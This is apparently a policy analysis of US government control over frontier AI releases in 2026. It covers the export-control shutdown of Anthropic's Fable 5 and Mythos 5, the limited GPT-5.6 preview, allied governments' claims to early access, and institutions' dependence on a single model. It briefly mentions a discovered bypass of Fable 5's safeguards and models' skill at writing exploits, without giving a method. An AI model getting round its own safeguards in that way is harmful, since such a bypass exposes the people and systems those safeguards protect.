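News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public may get the model well after partners do. If a developer plans to admit partners on October 1 and the public on November 30, the government could have the model from September 1, 90 days before the public. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days instead of 30, while some in the industry wanted 14.

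The government's month of early access may shorten the partners' head start. In the earlier invented example, defenders had a 180-day lead and needed 165 days to find and fix a flaw, so they finished 15 days before attackers caught up. If defenders get the model 30 days later and attackers catch up on the same date, defenders finish 15 days too late. The partners lose no time if the government examines an early version while the developer is still working on the model. But officials reportedly asked companies in August for versions as close to release as possible, which leaves less time for the government's review to overlap with development.

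The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set an end date for the partners' early access. Just Security therefore warns that the government and a developer could limit a covered model to a small group indefinitely. Within a day or so of the order's signing, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach the relevant agencies and position themselves for selection.

Under section 3(c), officials cannot use section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The order does not prevent licensing under other laws, because section 5 expressly preserves the powers those laws give departments. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a license under export law ten days later without violating the text. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

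### The June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the company released both models. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The copy Bloomberg saw threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to its story, which News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals in California as well as in China. Anthropic could still serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

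The order followed the discovery of a bypass in Fable 5's safeguards. In the letter, however, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, since he could have named a risk without offering evidence for it.

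A ban covering every foreigner applies to a British hospital as much as to a Russian spy agency. The administration could reply that a narrower ban would have failed because nobody can pick out the spies among millions of anonymous accounts. That is a reasonable argument about hosted models in general, but it would apply equally to GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 had done in the bypass.

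The process was quick. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Anthropic had given the US government access to Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic, which has an interest in a favorable assessment, also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards on a model that another part had already forced offline.

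For two weeks, nobody outside the company could use either model. Some reports wrongly claimed that Fable 5 had returned around June 18, and one version of the claim said it had identity checks and location limits. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) withdrew its report of a return on June 22 because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted the approved organizations listed in an annex to his letter from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that more than 100 US institutions were regaining access.

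The version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, thus came back first. This order makes more sense if the problem was who might be using the models than if it was the bypass, because Mythos 5 would do the same work without one. Officials could check a list of 100 institutions but not the general public. This is also the clearest case so far of a government acting as gatekeeper, because Commerce decided by name who could use a private company's product.

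Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that he had spent the time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work. But in the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on returning Mythos 5 to its remaining partners, although it no longer needed a license.

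### GPT-5.6 and the question of who chose the partners

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model from a full launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, had also spoken to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

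OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on." OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from users and defenders. The company accepted the limit because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

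| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Selected partners | Not released |
| June 12 | Suspended | Suspended | Not released |
| June 26 | Suspended | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 organizations |
| July 1 | Public | Access restored | Limited preview |
| July 8 | Public | Access restored | Government reportedly clears broad release |

The administration stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' source, who denied that the government was becoming more heavy-handed. OpenAI's own results support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Since Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, officials could reasonably ask about OpenAI's safeguards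 before it released a similar model to everyone.

It is less clear who chose the 20. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, while Axios described the partners as government-approved and Quartz (2026) called the result a "state-curated access list." OpenAI's wording would be accurate whether officials approved each name or only received the list.

On July 17, CNBC reported that the White House was now dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The story, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. One of them expected every future group of partners to need explicit government approval through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, saying "decisions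 on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

The executive order describes a clearinghouse for finding and repairing flaws and gives it no role in selecting who gets a model. The order also lets the government and developers choose partners together, but if officials can veto any name, joint choice is hard to distinguish from government approval. CNBC's sources may well have described the White House's intentions correctly, but later events only partly match their account. In October, the government helped review new applicants for the highest tier of Anthropic's verification program, while Anthropic vetted the lower tiers itself.

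### The unpublished framework

The White House confirmed on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework. It went over the framework with companies the next day but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people briefed at the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Several offices share the review, and no single office is in charge. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

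One reported rule would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, in which case the government would interrupt the internal use that normally comes before every other stage. For a company whose engineers do much of their work with the new model, that could be the most burdensome part of the arrangement. But the executive order also calls for protection against insider risks when the government receives a model, so the rule may apply to government officials instead, and outsiders can't tell which without the text.

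The benchmark should stay secret because a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. These risks don't explain why the public can't know who selects trusted partners, how long their early access lasts, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models. The exemption seems odd as a safety measure, because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release matters most for them. But a voluntary American framework could hardly make Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI submit their models. If it covered open weights, it would mainly slow American developers that publish them. The exemption may not help those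 developers either. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model, and that some people think the exclusion could hurt these companies by steering customers to closed models that look government-approved.

Pressure to publish the review framework grew during the autumn. Five Democratic senators had already asked for the standards behind the reviews and the basis for the June controls. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the text in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on October 13, and it was unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing covered models with foreign governments. No official text seems to have appeared by early December. The government also does not seem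 to have announced whether the strongest models of the autumn, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, counted as covered.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's permission to release a product and faces penalties for releasing it without permission. No US law requires such permission for AI models in general. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June controls, the GPT-5.6 preview and the secret framework together amount to such a system. The center is a liberal think tank, and Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October piece on open questions, so the two are not independent sources. But Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also refers to a "de facto licensing regime," and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) used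 similar words about the June controls.

The claim is true only if the government can stop a release. It showed in June that it could, at least with a hosted model whose developer can't tell Americans from foreigners. A company with good identity checks could keep serving US citizens. No court seems to have examined the June order, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. But Commerce cited existing export laws, which gave it a stronger position than the executive order alone would have.

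In practice, developers also have to wait for the government's approval. OpenAI waited with GPT-5.6, and Altman's remark about an open launch is good evidence that it would otherwise have released the model to everyone in June. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for release. If a company planned to release a model, held it back at the government's request and released it once officials were satisfied, there is little practical difference from formal approval, though the White House can truthfully say it issued none.

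The claim also assumes that companies comply because they fear the consequences of refusing, and the evidence for this is more mixed. OpenAI began discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's models went offline, and it may have wanted help with security or influence over the coming rules. Just Security suggests that the leading firms gain from a partnership with the White House because it helps them keep out competitors. However, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that developers saw a need to cooperate to avoid harsher measures, and they had seen one such measure by late June.

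A simple calculation shows how such a threat can work without anyone repeating it. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days from its preview to the reported green light. If a day offline did as much harm as a day's delay, waiting would make sense only if the chance of a similar shutdown were above 63 percent (12/19). But a shutdown also breaks products that customers have already built. If a day offline did five times as much harm, waiting would make sense at a risk above about 13 percent (12/95). OpenAI couldn't have known either length of time in advance, but with Anthropic's public model still offline, it had reason to take the risk seriously.

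Finally, a licensing system applies to models in general and not just to two emergencies. This is the weakest part of the case, because the framework suggests a standing practice but leaves out open models and, according to Axios' sources, probably many companies with less advanced systems. No developer is publicly known to have declined the 30-day review and released a covered model anyway. If one did so without consequences, there would be stronger evidence that the review is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees the program as a "soft compliance" system in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

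Much of the dispute is about what "voluntary" means. The White House is right that the executive order imposes no legal duty to submit a model, but its critics are also right that refusing could seriously harm a company. The critics' description seems accurate for the strongest closed models in June and July 2026. It is plausible but unproven for the autumn, because the government hasn't released information on how often companies submit models or what happens when officials object.

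The companies support some government power over releases. Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Some of the strongest opposition to restricted releases has come from Trump's allies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race.

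The present arrangement is in some ways worse for a developer than a proper license. A license applicant can usually read the standard, submit evidence of meeting it, and appeal a refusal. A frontier developer faces a classified threshold and undefined terms, and the officials who decide may have other dealings with the company. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026 over whether the company is a "supply chain risk." This doesn't prove that the dispute influenced the June order, and Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But without stated reasons, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether the company was treated fairly.

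## Other states: how early access became a diplomatic claim

A geopolitical claim to access is a request by a state, or by a body such as a central bank or the European Commission, to get a model no later than another country's institutions do. Claude Mythos Preview prompted many such claims in April 2026. All 11 outside partners that Anthropic named at launch were American, and only one was a bank.

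Governments and regulators can make the claim on four grounds, and often combine them:

- Exposure: our banks and power companies run the same software as yours, so the same flaws endanger them.
- Alliance: you already trust us with intelligence and weapons, so you can trust us with this.
- Regulatory authority: our law lets us examine models that companies offer here.
- Market size: your companies earn a lot from our customers and will want to keep them.

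These grounds support different requests. A bank that wants to repair its systems needs the model for months, while a regulator may need it only long enough to test it. The grounds also appeal to different parties. An alliance gives the US government a reason to help, while a large market matters mainly to the developer.

### European banks and the exposure claim

In mid-April, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) began gathering information about Mythos so they could question banks about their preparedness. Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of American banks the week before.

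On April 21, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions." His argument was as much about competition as security, because JPMorganChase could test its systems with Anthropic's Mythos and Deutsche Bank could not. Eight days later, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, made the security case. He said in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026) that German banks understood the threat but, without the model, could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying." He wanted the Commission and European governments to ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States," for access.

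A bank needs its own access least for software that everyone uses, even though the exposure claim sounds strongest there. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows with Mythos and fixes it, a bank in Frankfurt can install the fix on the same day as a bank in New York. The Frankfurt bank needs the model for code that none of the partners will check, such as its own payment system. Suppose the bank's software has 1,000 serious flaws, 800 of them in products that Glasswing partners maintain. If the partners fix all of those, early access can help the bank only with the other 200. Some of these may be in programs from small suppliers, and The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reports that the ECB was particularly worried about contractors.

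It is also unclear how much harm a few months' wait would do. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already using less advanced models to fix their own security flaws. Nobody had publicly reported an attack on a European institution using Mythos. But that mostly suggests that few attackers had the model, and the banks were worried about what would happen once many attackers had something like it.

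A bigger problem is that exposure alone is too broad a reason to grant access. Banks in Shanghai and Moscow run much of the same software, so they would qualify on the same grounds. A claimant also needs to show that it can be trusted with the model.

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned of the opposite danger in Bloomberg's *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk*, where a spokesperson said that "uncontrolled and immediate availability" of such models would be a systemic risk. Attackers could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all existing software at once. The quote covers only uncontrolled and immediate availability, so FINMA could consistently support a Swiss bank's access under strict controls, although some coverage presented the warning as opposition to giving banks the model at all. The warning does count against extending access to Nagel's "all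 relevant institutions," because each added institution brings in more people who could misuse or leak the model.

### The Commission, OpenAI and the White House

Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported on April 21 that the rollout to those banks might take days or weeks. When euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos on May 4, their governments still had no access. According to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, the White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations. Officials worried about misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. The National Security Agency was already using the model.

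European politicians nevertheless directed much of their anger at Anthropic. By May 11, the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with the company without getting access, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters. Anthropic had also declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms."

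Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), suggested that Anthropic may have waited because it wanted the best outside testers and as little risk of a leak as possible. The EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity," while Britain's AI Security Institute had a record of testing models.

OpenAI took advantage of the delay. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads its work with governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new cyber model, and OpenAI also began contacting member states (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). This offer is the best evidence that market size helps governments get access, because a company that hopes to sell to European governments has a reason to help them while its main rival can't.

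But a large market gives a state influence over a developer only if the developer is free to choose its customers. Anthropic wanted to add partners in April but could not persuade the White House to agree. More business from Europe would not have removed that obstacle.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on May 29, and the company then offered ENISA access. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, and the EU still had to set up secure arrangements for it. Some reports treated the offer as access already granted.

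### Japan's agreement with the US Treasury

Japan negotiated with the US government and got a quicker answer. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said Bessent told her on May 12 of plans to give Japan access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). On June 2, three weeks after the meeting, she announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had joined Project Glasswing.

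Her remarks, in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), appeal to both alliance and exposure. She thanked the US side for honoring a commitment between the two finance ministries and pointed to the large volume of instantaneous transactions between the two countries. The point about transactions is stronger than the ordinary exposure claim, because an attack on a Japanese bank could also hurt an American one, which gives the United States a selfish reason to help.

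But the same is true of German banks, and Germany is also a US ally, so neither reason explains why Japan came before the EU. Japan probably gained more from having one minister who could ask for access, accept the terms and prepare the banks, while the Commission had to negotiate on behalf of an agency that served 27 countries.

Japan had access on June 2, but Katayama said that the start of testing was a separate matter and that the outside vendors who build much of the Japanese banks' software would have to take part. Japan also had a second source in OpenAI, which had told her on May 29 that it would give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, "in coordination with the U.S. government," as she put it at an earlier Financial Services Agency press conference.

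### What the June order did to allies

The June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also applied to allies, and the British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Other reports of the refusal cite the same unnamed source, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected to lift the restrictions globally rather than country by country. They later did so. In the meantime, they exempted a list of US institutions but apparently no allied country.

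Japan's alliance with the US helped it when the US government was deciding whom to add, but alliances didn't protect anyone when the government decided to stop all foreign access. Membership of Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance meant to counter Chinese AI, made no visible difference either. Its members include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Israel, and India joined in February. Little is public about whether South Korea or India sought access to Mythos.

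Allies responded in different ways. At the G7 summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. The EU opened talks with the White House. Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool* reported on June 25 that Japan's three largest banks had become eligible for an advanced Google tool. Having Google as a third American supplier would help Japan if only Anthropic had problems, but not if the US government restricted all three companies.

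Reports conflict over what Europeans lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that the order cut off, but also describes ENISA as still in talks only days earlier. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, likewise says ENISA lost access. Since ENISA had no working access in early June and was still negotiating terms over the summer, it most likely lost the prospect of access rather than a model it was using. Several reports name NATO as a Glasswing member, but they don't show when it began using the model or whether it had to stop.

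Some partners kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. According to Heise, several companies told Bloomberg they still had it, but only the network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed this officially. Reports about Japan seem to conflict. At a Financial Services Agency press conference on June 16, a reporter said the government and some banks could currently use Mythos, while Jiji Press wrote nine days later that Anthropic had suspended supply. Both could be right if Japan kept Mythos Preview but could not get Mythos 5.

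### The EU's legal powers and the version it received

The Commission gained a further argument on August 2, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. RUSI explains that Articles 91 and 92 let the AI Office demand information about these models and evaluate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* says the Act cannot compel an American company to share its most powerful model with European regulators. That claim seems too strong for a model the company offers in the EU, but it is closer to the truth for Mythos, which Anthropic had kept off the general market.

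Even a clear right to evaluate Mythos would not have given banks what they wanted, because the AI Office could use it to check whether the model was dangerous but not to search a German bank's code for flaws. Legal power can also make developers less willing to cooperate. RUSI notes that they hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. They may have been more willing to give access to ENISA, which does not regulate AI models.

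On September 10, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September 3 release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether its new powers helped secure access. Its confirmation came 39 days after those powers took effect, which is consistent with either legal pressure or the end of a slow negotiation.

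The June order explains only part of the delay. ENISA waited 101 days from the first reports of Anthropic's offer to the Commission's confirmation, and the order was in force for 18 of them. The US government may also have delayed access after the order ended. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organizations at that point. There was at least one exception, since Britain's institute was testing the model in July.

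By September, the public record of who outside the United States had which version looked like this:

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tested by mid-April | Tested in July | Reportedly no access |
| Japanese government and some banks | Access from June 2 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| ENISA | Offered, but apparently never used | Access confirmed September 10 | No access |
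| NATO | Reported as a Glasswing member; version unclear | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

ENISA therefore got Mythos 5 when a newer version already existed. If access to each version takes months to negotiate and the next version arrives sooner, a state can succeed in every negotiation and still always be a version behind. A standing agreement that covers future versions would be more useful to the EU than access to any single version. The Commission also has to settle which safeguards apply, because neither it nor Anthropic has disclosed the configuration ENISA is testing, according to The Next Web.

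### China: excluded from one model, supplier of others

Anthropic's terms prohibit use in Greater China, so Chinese firms could not expect access at a later stage either. Heise reports that Goldman Sachs and then JPMorgan cut off access for their Hong Kong staff to comply. China has an enormous market and plenty of exposed software, so its exclusion shows that these do little to support a claim to access when the US government and the developer don't trust the claimant.

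The exclusion hurts software security, since the Chinese firms in Mosk's study fell behind Glasswing's partners in finding flaws. Some of those firms sell routers and phones abroad, so a family in Brazil may be using a less secure router because its maker could not use Mythos. Giving the maker the model would risk giving it to Chinese intelligence. A partner could instead test the router's finished software and report the flaws to the maker, which would help the family without giving anyone in China access to the model.

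China also supplies models to countries that are waiting for American ones. The US review framework leaves out open models and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, expressly doesn't restrict them after release. Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two leading Chinese models. Despite this exemption, the US government has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them.

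Open Chinese models appeal to third countries because an agency can download one without the US government's approval, and nobody can switch off its copy. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI program builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. An agency that chooses an open model gives up some capability, but the longer a restricted American model stays unavailable, the smaller that loss becomes, because the best open model keeps improving.

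### Whether the order of access started the push for domestic AI

The June shutdown led politicians in several countries to demand AI that no foreign government could switch off. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a former French prime minister, a presidential candidate and members of the European Parliament making this demand. But many of the decisions came before June 12, and some came before Mythos.

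| Date in 2026 | Decision | Did the order of access cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Chile's president announces Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America | No, Mythos Preview was not out |
| By June 1 | The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral begin developing a European alternative to Mythos | Probably, at least in part |
| June 3 | The Commission proposes its Technological Sovereignty Package | Very unlikely |
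| Before June 12 | Britain sets up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers | No clear link |
| June | BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others announce plans for a "fully sovereign" British model | Perhaps the timing |
| Due by year-end | The Commission and ENISA plan a secure platform for testing advanced models | Probably hastened it |

The Commission's package is by far the largest item. It aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. One of its proposed laws would triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. The Commission published the package 57 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is very little time to draft two major laws. Europe also had older reasons to want the package. It bought more than 80 percent of its technology from outside the EU, and disputes with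 the Trump administration over tariffs and Greenland had made that dependence look risky.

The decisions after June 12 are smaller or less definite. Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but Nolan mentioned those talks just four days after the order, so they had probably begun before it. The Commission had not settled how to finance its package. Under its proposals, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble."

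The French politicians' speeches are evidence of a reaction to American control, not to Europe's later access. They would probably have made the same speeches even if Anthropic had given European banks Mythos Preview on April 7, because the June order would still have cut those banks off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The BNP Paribas project is better evidence that staged access had an effect, because it began while American banks had Mythos and European banks didn't. Judging by these dates, staging sped up a push that was already under way and gave it a more specific purpose in cybersecurity.

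A domestic model may not satisfy the exposure claim anyway. Mistral's models lag behind the American ones, and a bank that checks its code with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one can find. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race, and favors smaller models and alliances with like-minded countries. Her argument is good for most uses of AI but weaker for finding security flaws, where missing one can be enough to allow a break-in. For European banks, the testing platform due at the end of 2026 could be more useful in the short run than a European rival to Mythos, if American companies agree to put their newest models on it.

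## Institutional dependency: what happens when access is withdrawn

An institution's dependency on a model is the loss it would suffer if its access ended at short notice. Heavy use doesn't always create much dependency. Suppose a hospital uses a model to translate 5,000 letters a day and to check chemotherapy doses 20 times a month. It depends on the model far more for the dose checks, because it has validated no other model for them and doing so would take 60 days. It could move the translation to any of several other models in an afternoon.

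Contractual lock-in is also different from dependency. A town that has paid for two years of a chatbot nobody uses is locked in, but it would lose only money if the chatbot were withdrawn. The hospital could be free to cancel at any time and still be in trouble if the developer withdrew access.

### How early access could create dependency

Institutions can rebuild their procedures around one model. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March 2026 that Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's military software for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude. Prompts written for one model may work worse on another, so institutions have to test them all again. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their validation procedures, promises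 to customers or industry rules required a fresh review before they switched. Such a review might take weeks, even if changing the model's name in the code takes an hour.

Staff also learn to work with a particular model, though this probably matters less. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US defense official says their team must run every product through AI at least once, partly because using it is "a different skill." Most of that skill should carry over to another model, since someone who can check one model's summary of a contract can check another's. If staff forget how to do the work unaided, they depend on having some model, but not necessarily the original one.

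Free credits can lead an institution to build something it wouldn't have paid for. A Project Glasswing partner might use its credits to scan all its code every night, then have to pay or stop when the credits run out. Fable 5 subscribers faced a similar choice in July, after a shorter period of access. Anthropic included the model in most paid plans through July 7, for up to half of a user's weekly limit. Mehta (2026) reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that users would then have to pay for what they used. A week is too short to reorganize much work around a model, and customers had notice of the charge, so they could decide whether Fable 5 was worth the money before the included access ended.

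Security work is harder to stop halfway. Researchers by convention publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic's first update on Glasswing. Suppose a partner finds 300 flaws in other people's software and loses the model on day 30. The maintainers still have 60 days to fix them, and the partner holds a list that any attacker would like to steal. But only finding the flaws required that model. A weaker public model can help write the patches, so the partner mainly loses the ability to find more flaws.

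Finally, early partners can influence the product. If a developer adjusts its safeguards because Amazon's programmers complain about false alarms, the next version will suit those programmers better than a rival's model does, and Amazon will lose more by leaving. Later customers have less chance to shape the model. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft its system for scoring jailbreaks, so some partners do have influence, but outsiders don't seem to know how much they have changed the models themselves.

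### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US export control order of June 12, 2026 led to a rare example of a popular model being withdrawn. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. Customers had at most that long to prepare, and anyone who missed the news that Friday evening had no warning.

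Willison's error message had instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 only two weeks earlier, and all of its models except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept working. Customers lost what Fable 5 could do better than the next best model, and the difference was most noticeable on long tasks that Fable 5 could complete by itself.

Some of them had trouble anyway. Sean McDonnell, a British business owner, lost the model in the middle of a project but had a backup plan, according to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, claimed hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Carns was surely right that they lost access, but no report seems to name a hospital that had to stop treating patients or cancel anything.

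Companies could have relied on Fable 5 without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig warned that some software automatically adopts a developer's latest model, and advised companies to look for the model's name in their routing rules and test systems. A firm with such software might have started using Fable 5 on June 9 and found its product broken on June 12, while a firm that had set its software to stay on Opus 4.8 would have noticed no change.

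Customers who bought access through a cloud provider waited longest. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 but promised only to bring it back to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible." Many companies buy through a cloud provider because they already have a contract and a security review in place. These customers could not get the model back until the cloud provider had acted too.

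There are no good public figures on what customers switched to. Opus 4.8 was the obvious choice because it needed no new contract, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available too. In *First Takes*, the research firm Gartner judged the tactical impact limited and advised companies to design systems that can run on more than one model.

That judgment seems right, but the shutdown was an easy test. Fable 5 was three days old, so hardly anyone had had time to rebuild procedures around it, and its predecessor was still available. An order covering every Claude model would have been a much harder test. An order covering Mythos Preview would also have been harder for Glasswing's first partners, who had been using that model for 66 days.

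### What European executives changed

European executives mostly changed what they said and planned. Marc Warner, the chief technology officer of Accenture, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had taken the idea of a US cutoff seriously before that weekend. He advised companies to reduce their most critical dependencies while alternatives mature, instead of abandoning American technology overnight. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said customers now saw the matter as one of business continuity, though he has a commercial interest in that view because UpCloud sells an alternative to American clouds.

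Birchall cites a survey by another cloud company, CUDO Compute, in which 46 percent of British organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets. But 43 percent said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty, and Warner thought most executives he spoke to would agree even after the shutdown. Companies also had few alternatives. Mistral's models trailed the American ones, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that the strongest open models were Chinese. A European firm could run one on its own machines without sending data to China, but it would risk its reputation, and the US government might restrict those models next.

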